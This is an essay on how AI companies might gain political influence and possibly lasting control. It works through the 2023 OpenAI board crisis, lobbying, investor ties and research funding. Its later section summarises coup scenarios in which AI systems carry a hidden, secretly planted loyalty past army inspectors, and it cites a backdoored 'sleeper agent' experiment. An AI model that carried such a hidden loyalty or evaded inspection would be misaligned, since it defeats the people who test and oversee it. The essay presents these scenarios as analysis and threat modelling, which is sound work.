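A party needs brokers to find out who is poor and who is undecided. An AI provider could learn much of this from conversations, since someone who asks an assistant to explain a benefit claim or compare two candidates reveals a lot about their income and politics. The provider also wouldn't have to worry about brokers keeping gifts meant for voters.

In Stokes's terms, though, the provider would know people's political leanings but not their votes. Users might tell the assistant how they had voted, or fill in a ballot with its help, as some Americans did in 2026, but they could lie if they expected a reward for the right answer. With p close to zero, the provider could buy votes only from people who hardly cared about the result.

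Rewarding only political supporters would also be difficult. Plunkitt could give a job to one man and refuse it to the next, whereas AI providers sell most subscriptions at a published price. To build a clientele, a provider would have to give some users a discount or a better model in return for political help. Several employees would have to know about this, and it would leave records. Paying for votes is also a crime in most democracies. The reward would be worth only as much as its advantage over what a rival offers.

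Political acts other than voting would be easier to reward. If an assistant drafts a letter to a member of parliament and sends it from the user's account, the provider can know it was sent. A provider could also remind only users who share its views to vote, without paying them. Uber's terms of service in 2017 already allowed it to use customers' information to tell them about elections and other political matters that affected its services. Tailoring the argument to each person would probably add little, because personal information made models only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

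The Chilean landowners delivered their workers' votes in bulk, so a party had to bargain with only a few people. An AI provider could likewise ask a handful of dependent firms for support instead of appealing to users directly, and those firms could then mobilise their employees. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and providers already choose which firms get some models early, so a provider could reward firms selectively much more easily than individual subscribers. But each firm would have to believe that refusing would hurt it more than angering its staff would.

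### Would users defend their assistant?

Platform power doesn't depend on private rewards, so a provider can have it while charging everyone the same price. ChatGPT has enough users, and unlike Airbnb's customers, they mostly use it where they vote.

Italy provided an early test in March 2023, when its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but the authority held firm. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's view that regulators and courts resist platforms better than elected politicians do. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and many more people would miss it now.

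Most proposed AI laws wouldn't take the service away. A rule about safety tests or accident reporting changes little that users notice, so they have little reason to protest. But a provider could claim that such a rule would force it to withdraw. Uber threatened to leave California in 2020, before voters passed Proposition 22, which let it avoid treating its drivers as employees. Uber and its allies also spent about $200 million on the campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

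An AI provider acting alone would find it harder to make this threat work. If OpenAI left a country and its rivals stayed, most users could switch to Claude or Gemini. The threat would be much stronger if all the leading providers made it together. Competition therefore limits each company's platform power more than it limits the industry's.

AI users have organised campaigns, but two of the best-known, over GPT-4o and the Pentagon deal, targeted OpenAI. The second also brought Claude some users who sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the government, which is closer to the alliance that Culpepper and Thelen describe. The AI industry has also used instrumental power on a large scale. The campaign group Leading the Future, for example, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

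AI companies also start with less public goodwill than older platforms had. Culpepper and Thelen cite a Pew survey from early 2018 in which 56 per cent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, but only 39 per cent wanted the government to do it. In a Pew report on AI from April 2025, 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. About six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that people can like an assistant and still distrust its maker. A leak of private conversations might turn even devoted users against a provider, at least for a while.

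But these polls may overstate how well support for regulation would survive a provider's campaign. They asked about regulation in general and didn't mention what users might lose, and the TikTok case suggests that support for a ban falls as it gets closer. In the same Pew report, about as many people doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively as doubted the companies.

An AI provider could also disguise a campaign in a way that Facebook couldn't. In 2015 Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free but limited version of the internet, and urged its users to send supportive comments to the telecoms regulator. Many sent almost the same text. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the plan in 2016. An AI assistant could write a different letter for every user, based on what it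 knew about their work and family. Officials might then be unable to tell an organised campaign from spontaneous letters. If they responded by ignoring all letters, people who had written their own would lose influence too.

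## What do ties to employees, officials, investors and researchers add?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The directors had ample formal authority because they controlled the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Altman had lost his board seat as well as his job, and he held no direct stake in the company.

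The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned that day in protest, and so did three senior researchers. Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to change its mind. On Sunday the board instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

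On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 500 people had signed their letter by that morning. Fortune (2023) soon reported more than 700 signatures from a staff of 770, and a later count was 745, or 97 per cent. Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them, and Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to Altman's return.

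By Emerson's rule, the staff had power over the board because the board needed them to keep working. They could also act together much more easily than Plunkitt's voters, since they worked for the same company and could see how many colleagues had signed.

The board could have escaped this dependence by finding other people to run OpenAI. That weekend the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, later testified that the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. The board could also have accepted a greater risk that the company would not survive. Sutskever recalled that executives warned OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that Helen Toner, another director, replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever disagreed,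 and on Monday he signed the staff's letter against the board.

### Loyalty, money or distrust of the board?

Much of what we know about people's motives comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The witnesses were under oath, but they were also defending their reputations.

The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) said that the sale was due to close in early December, that nobody had been paid yet, and that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would return. Shontell also understood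 that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff's letter, but didn't name the firm.

But the staff would have lost the same money if they had carried out their threat. Wccftech reported that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and that one employee doubted Microsoft would make up for their lost shares. Many didn't want to work at Microsoft anyway. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays interviews in which staff described the company as slow and bureaucratic. Many signatories were therefore probably bluffing, but the board couldn't tell how many, and it would have been in serious trouble if even a third of them had left.

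People did not need to be personally loyal to Altman to sign the letter. Sutskever, who signed it, had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who also signed. At the trial she said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to CNA's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But she had wanted him back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said at the time that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted the team reunited, as Shontell reports, and he later testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his shares. Loyalty better explains why Brockman and three researchers resigned on the first day, before the letter and Microsoft's job offer.

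The board had also given people little reason to trust it. In their coverage of the trial for The Verge, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) quote Murati as saying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered, because almost everyone signed. If only half had signed, we could check whether people with more shares were more likely to sign. Peer pressure makes the number even harder to interpret. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who didn't sign risked being left at a company with a third of its staff. Wccftech reports that some people felt pressured to sign. Money and fear of collapse seem to best explain the size of the revolt, since they gave even people who distrusted Altman a reason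 to want him back.

### Can employees use this leverage for other ends?

In July 2026, employees used the same kind of collective pressure for a different purpose, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" about how fast AI companies should advance. This cause is harder to organise around because slower development may make employees' shares worth less, whereas in 2023 the staff protected the value of their shares by demanding Altman's return. The threat to leave is also weaker if every likely new employer is moving just as fast.

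Employees have sometimes won disputes with their employers. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when other technology companies were already competing openly for military work.

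AI systems that do research could weaken this leverage. If 500 of a company's 700 researchers leave, and all 700 contributed equally, the company loses 71 per cent of its research. If AI systems do 80 per cent of the work and the remaining 200 researchers can direct all of them, the company loses only 71 per cent of the human share, or about 14 per cent of the total. But if each researcher directs systems that nobody else understands, the loss is still 71 per cent. A company that wanted to depend less on its staff would therefore make sure that others could take over each person's work, which is also ordinary good management.

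Automation would also change how many people have to agree. A company that needs only 30 researchers would struggle if more than a few left, and a group that small can organise easily. But the company could also afford to pay each of them an enormous sum to stay, and workers who might once have joined them would have no work to withhold, because it would have been automated.

### What are contacts in government worth?

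Claims about companies and officials often don't distinguish between access, influence and an effect on a decision. A company has access if an official takes its call or meets its lobbyist, which is fairly easy to document. It has influence if the contact changes what the official thinks or proposes. It has affected a decision only if the government would otherwise have decided differently, which is very hard to prove.

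*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measures what people will pay for access. It tracks the revenue of American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator after that senator left office. The lobbyists still knew the law as well as before, so a sudden drop in revenue should reflect the lost contact. Revenue fell immediately by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist, and did not recover. The drop was larger when the senator had sat on powerful committees.

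So clients pay for contacts, but they may be overpaying, because the study doesn't show that any law changed as a result. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which suggests that clients valued their other contacts or their knowledge of how Congress works.

In 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested directly whether political donations increase access to officials. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated to political campaigns, but told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when their office had been told. This is unusually strong evidence that donations help donors get meetings, but again the researchers didn't measure what the meetings achieved.

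### Who has moved between governments and AI companies?

People have moved in both directions, and to several companies.

| Person | Government role | Company role |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer until 2021; head of the White House science office from 2025 | Executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data, in between |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency until February 2024 | OpenAI's board from June 2024 |
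| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Anthropic from 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Army reserve officer from June 2025 | OpenAI's chief product officer when he joined the reserve |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from October 2025 |
| George Osborne | British finance minister until 2016 | OpenAI, to work with governments, announced December 2025 |
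| Cédric O | French digital minister until May 2022 | Adviser and shareholder at Mistral AI from 2023 |

Sunak had to consult a committee on former ministers' jobs, which publicly advised him not to lobby the British government for two years after leaving office. He said he would give his pay to charity. Osborne had been out of government too long to need its advice. Such rules cover lobbying fairly well, but they don't stop a former minister from explaining to a company how his old colleagues think.

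Cédric O's case comes closest to showing influence. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. O was publicly warning that the rules could kill Mistral, and he knew the French government well. But France had its own reasons to protect its most promising AI company and might have taken the same position without him. The final law imposed duties on general-purpose models, with lighter ones for many open models, so Mistral got only part of what it wanted.

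Some officials keep business interests while they serve. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, began advising President Trump on AI in 2025 while remaining at his firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him written waivers from conflict-of-interest rules after he agreed to sell some holdings. That November, he or his firm still held 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to *The New York Times*. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. The stakes gave Sacks a conflict of interest, but they don't show which policies he would have favoured without them.

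Private meetings can also end without a sale. Britain's published quarterly lists of ministers' meetings show that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dined with Altman in March and April 2025. The *Guardian* reported that they had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, which might have cost £2 billion. Kyle apparently never took the idea seriously. That July his department signed a general agreement with OpenAI to explore uses of AI in public services, but did not commit to buying anything.

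The AI Now Institute sees a stronger effect in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported it, but much of the industry opposed it, and eight Democratic members of Congress warned that it could harm the state's economy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill under what AI Now calls immense pressure. Newsom said he objected because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The next year he signed a narrower AI safety law, which is consistent with both AI Now's explanation and his own.

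### What do governments get from these ties?

Governments often need people who have built advanced models, and most of them have worked for a handful of companies. Britain's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who had both worked at OpenAI, as its chief scientist and chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. A ban on hiring from AI companies would have left both institutes with fewer people able to judge the companies' claims.

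Some evidence suggests that lobbyists also supply expertise. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found a group of American lobbyists whom even politicians of the opposing party listened to, presumably because they knew their subject. But lobbyists also tended to follow the politicians they knew to new committees, even when this meant working on new subjects, and connections earned them a premium more reliably than expertise did.

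AI Now objects that the British and American institutes developed many of their safety tests with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, and that governments therefore regulated AI on the industry's terms. The worry about who sets the standards is fair, but neither country had a law that let officials test a model before its release. The US institute got that access through voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so the alternative at the time was probably no testing. Voluntary access does make officials dependent on the companies, because a company that dislikes the results can end it.

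Expertise is most useful to a government when it comes from more than one source. An official who used to work at OpenAI can explain how a safety test works, and one from a university or a rival company can point out what the first takes for granted.

### How much influence do investors have?

In November 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, which dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Nadella said publicly that he would "definitely want some governance changes", according to Fortune (2023).

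By the day after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready to file for a new subsidiary to take OpenAI's staff, and the company estimated that absorbing the whole team would cost about $25 billion, according to court documents summarised in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Murati feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and xAI, and rallied them around Microsoft and Salesforce to hold the company together, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*.

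Microsoft also discussed who should govern OpenAI next. In a text conversation with Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. Greene never joined the board. The exchange shows that Microsoft had access and tried to influence the choice, but she might not have been chosen anyway. When the new board was announced, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) called the changes a first step towards better governance. Microsoft then gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 as competition authorities took an interest.

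Nadella once said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Robertson and colleagues report that the remark terrified Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness. Nadella testified that he meant Microsoft's rights to the technology, which it would have kept if OpenAI had collapsed. But Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, Nadella wrote to colleagues in 2022 that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft then overtook it.

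### Suppliers that own their customers

Many AI developers now buy from companies that own part of them, and one has arranged to own part of a supplier.

| Announced | What the developer got | What it agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic: another $4 billion from Amazon, making $8 billion in all | Amazon's cloud services and chips, as its main supplier for training models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: the right to acquire up to 160 million shares in the chip company AMD, about a tenth of it | Up to six gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips |
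| October 2025 | OpenAI: a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27 per cent | $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| November 2025 | Anthropic: up to $10 billion from the chip company Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, running on Nvidia's chips |

A cloud company can benefit from investing in an AI developer even if it never gives the developer orders. If it invests $5 billion and the developer spends $4 billion of that on the cloud company's computers, the investor gets most of its money back as revenue and keeps its shares. The developer gets computers it could not otherwise afford, but builds its systems around one supplier's equipment.

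In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received large financial stakes and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control, and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, and the cloud companies gained sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for these developers to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power, but they didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

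Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI soon after Altman's return. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained control of the company, so there was no new merger to investigate. Material influence legally means the ability to affect another company's policy, so the finding doesn't identify any decision that Microsoft changed. In November 2024 the authority had decided that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court filings reported in 2025, but had no votes or board seats.

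In an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Cecilia Rikap makes the much bolder claim that Microsoft, Amazon and Google can plan the whole network of AI research through their investments, free cloud credits and hiring. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and many of its staff, which gave it much of what it would have gained by buying the company. Rikap also suggests that Microsoft backs competing developers so that each stays specialised and none becomes a rival.

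But the large developers have since become less dependent on any one cloud company. In 2025 OpenAI signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with other suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic now has Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both investors and suppliers. By Emerson's rule, a developer with three suppliers competing for its business has considerable power over each of them. Rikap's argument fits a small start-up much better, because the start-up may have only one source of free credits.

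Cross-investment could still give these companies common interests, as J. P. Morgan's interlocking boards may have done. Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose money if a price war destroyed both companies' profits. But it would probably also gain from more use of its cloud, and the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic shows little sign of softening.

### Does company money shape research?

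Academic researchers depend on AI companies partly because they can't afford to build large models themselves. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that industry produced 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. Nearly 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies also fund university research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of the computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies.

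These figures measure reliance, and a grant doesn't necessarily change a researcher's findings. Medicine provides better evidence of an effect. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Some sponsors may have tested better products, but the larger figure for conclusions suggests that interpretation also plays a part. The comparison with AI is loose, because a drug company usually pays for a trial of its own product, while much academic work on AI isn't about the funder's models.

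A closer case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI wrote to test models. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its contract kept Epoch from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. Nobody has shown that the funding inflated the score, but the limits on what Epoch could disclose made the score harder for outsiders to judge.

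Public computing could give researchers an alternative, but companies supply part of that too. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others contributed to a pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which began offering researchers computing power in 2024. AI Now complains that the government first presented the scheme as a counterweight to the industry, then recast it as a way to compete with other countries.

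### Charities that depend on AI wealth

Many organisations that study the dangers of AI rely on donors who made money from technology companies, including AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been one of the field's largest funders. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so the field may soon depend much more heavily on the company's success.

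Suppose a charity gets $6 million of its $10 million annual budget from people whose wealth is mostly in one AI company's shares. If those shares lost half their value and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the charity would lose $3 million a year. Staff who realised this might hesitate to call for a law that would sharply reduce the company's profits, even if no donor had ever mentioned the subject.

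Defenders of this funding answer that few other people would pay for the work, and that many donors got rich from AI because they took it seriously early, which is also why they worry about it. Some recipients have been openly critical of AI companies. Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, has long supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want governments to stop companies, including Anthropic, from building more powerful AI. This is strong evidence that at least one donor tolerates criticism of his own investment, but weaker evidence about the whole field, because a group that softened its views to please donors would be much harder to notice.

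A charity can also gain power over a company by funding it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later married him and co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement and other personal ties when it announced the grant. Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about Altman's dismissal, they asked about these connections and about an article in which Toner had praised Anthropic. The lawyers hinted that she had favoured a rival, although Sutskever had proposed the dismissal himself and opposed the merger with Anthropic. Even disclosed ties gave opponents a reason to doubt the motives of the people involved.

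## Could informal influence grow into lasting control?

A provider with devoted users, captive customers and friends in government could still lose its influence to a hostile parliament or a better rival. That influence would become lasting control only if a few people made important decisions for many, and nobody else had a realistic way to take that power back. The argument that this could happen has five steps.

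| Step | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wide dependence | Many people and institutions need AI for things they can't easily do without it | Strong for AI in general, weaker for any one company |
| Costly exit | Rivals are much worse, or moving to them is expensive | Mixed, since many users and firms do move |
| Influence over decisions | The provider gets voters, firms or officials to decide differently | Measurable effects on opinions, few proven effects on government decisions |
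| Weakened opposition | Courts, rivals, journalists, employees and voters can't or won't resist | A few cases, and many in which opponents won |
| Control that nobody can reverse | Opponents have no vote, strike, competitor or army left that would work | None from any AI company |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step in a chain like the one from informal influence to lasting control needs its own evidence. People who hand decisions to an AI system haven't lost control if they can still overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. They lose power permanently only when they also lose every realistic means of getting it back.

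The last step is the least supported. Few companies have ruled a country, and even the best-known one, the British East India Company, eventually lost its power. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that it had a private army, governed territory and collected taxes. The British state took over the company's rule in India in 1858, after a rebellion and about a century after it had conquered Bengal, but Indians remained under foreign rule.

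The likelihood of the whole chain depends a lot on whether each step makes the next one easier. As an invented example, suppose wide dependence already exists and each of the other four steps has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chain would then be completed about 6 per cent of the time. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, it would be completed about 41 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement between the writers below is about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and whether someone could skip the early steps.

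### Erosion and seizure together

In *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that three processes could reinforce one another. A small group might use AI to seize a government or another powerful institution. A company or country might become so rich that it could buy or bypass governments. Most people might lose the ability to understand what was happening, because their AI advisers were biased, events moved too fast, or powerful people hid what they were doing. Wealth would buy political influence, which would make it easier to seize power, and the public would be slow to resist either process if it didn't understand what was happening.

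Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional story about a company called Apex AI. In 2029, Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its systems then improve very quickly. The US government fears China and puts all American AI development under a secret council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

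By 2032 in the story, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize the council, but they see no need to, because their systems already draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

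Nobody in this story gets an independent second opinion on the merger. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, but those mostly run on models from Apex or Paradox, and both companies want the merger. If there were a dozen competing providers, some would gain from exposing the bad forecast. The story also assumes that Apex's systems favour the company too subtly for less advanced models to notice, and it is unclear whether any company could do that.

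80,000 Hours acknowledges that all this is uncertain, and the experts it consulted disagree about which of the three processes matters most. It considers the loss of public understanding the least studied of them, and doubts that this alone would lead to extreme concentration of power.

### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar see a sudden seizure of power as the main danger. Their Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could make one possible, even in an established democracy.

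- A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him or her.
- A few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy.

The second of these is the most specific to AI providers. In this scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which builds it into the one after that. Eventually an army buys models from a later generation, tests them, finds nothing wrong and puts them in charge of its robots. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it, so the disloyal systems might not need to be a majority.

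Part of this has experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted it deliberately and weren't trying to get it past an army's inspectors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also say that all three dangers require AI far more capable than existed when they wrote, and that the first two require governments and armies to have deployed it widely.

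A coup of this kind would skip most of the five steps. It would depend heavily on whether the armed forces relied on one supplier, not on whether ordinary users could switch to a rival or felt attached to their assistants. Contracts and friendships with officials could help a provider become that supplier. But heads of state and generals are at least as well placed to attempt a coup as company executives, so weakening a provider doesn't always make a coup less likely.

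### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no plot. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, who would have less to bargain with. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might pay more attention to those companies than to its voters.

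According to Kulveit and colleagues, the process would be hard to stop because every firm or state that kept people in important roles would risk losing to one that didn't. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to keep in others. For instance, people with no economic weight would find it harder to get laws passed in their favour. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* draws on conversations with Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, to argue that laws and elections are much easier to undermine once money and armed force are in a few hands and people can't tell what is true.

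This view doesn't imply that AI providers will end up in charge, because their executives could also lose influence if companies run mostly by AI did better than companies run by people. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* therefore distinguishes between power concentrating in a few hands and power moving to many AI systems.

Countries rich in oil offer a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves without relying on citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway is a democracy. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* argues that a country already rich and democratic would probably stay democratic even if natural resources made up 95 per cent of its economy. Norway is a single case, as the commenter admits, and its oil income has never come close to that share.

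Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. Most no longer work or fight, yet democracies spend large sums on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among people whose work is still needed, and that voting might protect them less if nobody's work were needed. That may be right, but no country has been in that position.

### Lords and vassals

The economist Yanis Varoufakis argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that large technology companies have already replaced capitalism with something closer to feudalism. In his view, Amazon isn't really a market, because one owner decides what each buyer sees and takes a cut from every seller. He compares sellers to vassals who pay to trade on a lord's land, and ordinary users to serfs whose unpaid activity makes the land more valuable.

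Littlejohn, who had not read Varoufakis, reaches a similar conclusion from English history in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*. He defines feudalism as political power held by large property-holders instead of public representatives. Henry VI was a weak king who couldn't reliably pay his soldiers and officials, so he left much of the work of government to nobles. One of them, the Earl of Warwick, grew rich enough to help put Edward IV on the throne in 1461, and later briefly restored Henry. Littlejohn sees a similar handover starting in Washington, where a government short of money and talent gives more and more of its work to technology companies.

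In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), the critic Evgeny Morozov rejected the feudal comparison that Varoufakis and others were making. He argues that companies such as Google behave like capitalists, because they invest heavily, produce something people want and compete for profit. He adds that capitalists have always used political power and taken things without paying for them, so these practices don't show that there is a new system. He also thinks the comparison diverts attention from the state, which did much to build these companies.

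Morozov's side of this argument is stronger for AI providers. A medieval serf couldn't legally leave the manor, whereas many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers do leave. Warwick also commanded England's largest standing army, at Calais, and AI providers have no soldiers. But Littlejohn's worry about outsourced government would still hold if a state couldn't overrule a company whose technology it needed, whether or not that is called "feudalism".

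### Jack Ma and Ant Group

China did so with a company that had more users than most AI providers have today. Jack Ma controlled Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, served more than a billion people. In October 2020, Ant was about to sell shares worth about $34 billion, which would have been the largest such sale in history. Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation.

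Officials summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale the next day. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had made the decision personally. Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators made Ant reorganise under stricter financial rules, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, keeping about 6 per cent of the votes. The regulators had some good reasons to act, since Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk.

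Alipay kept working while the government took power away from its owner, so its users had little reason to defend him. This is a weakness in platform power, because people who can't do without an app may not care who owns it. An AI provider's users might be just as indifferent if the government replaced its executives and kept the assistant running.

But Xi faced no free election or independent court. The case shows what an unrestrained state can do to a company, so it offers little reassurance to people worried about concentrated power.

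### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government had to deal with the courts when it tried to overrule Anthropic. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Claude was soon running on classified systems. American forces reportedly used it in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

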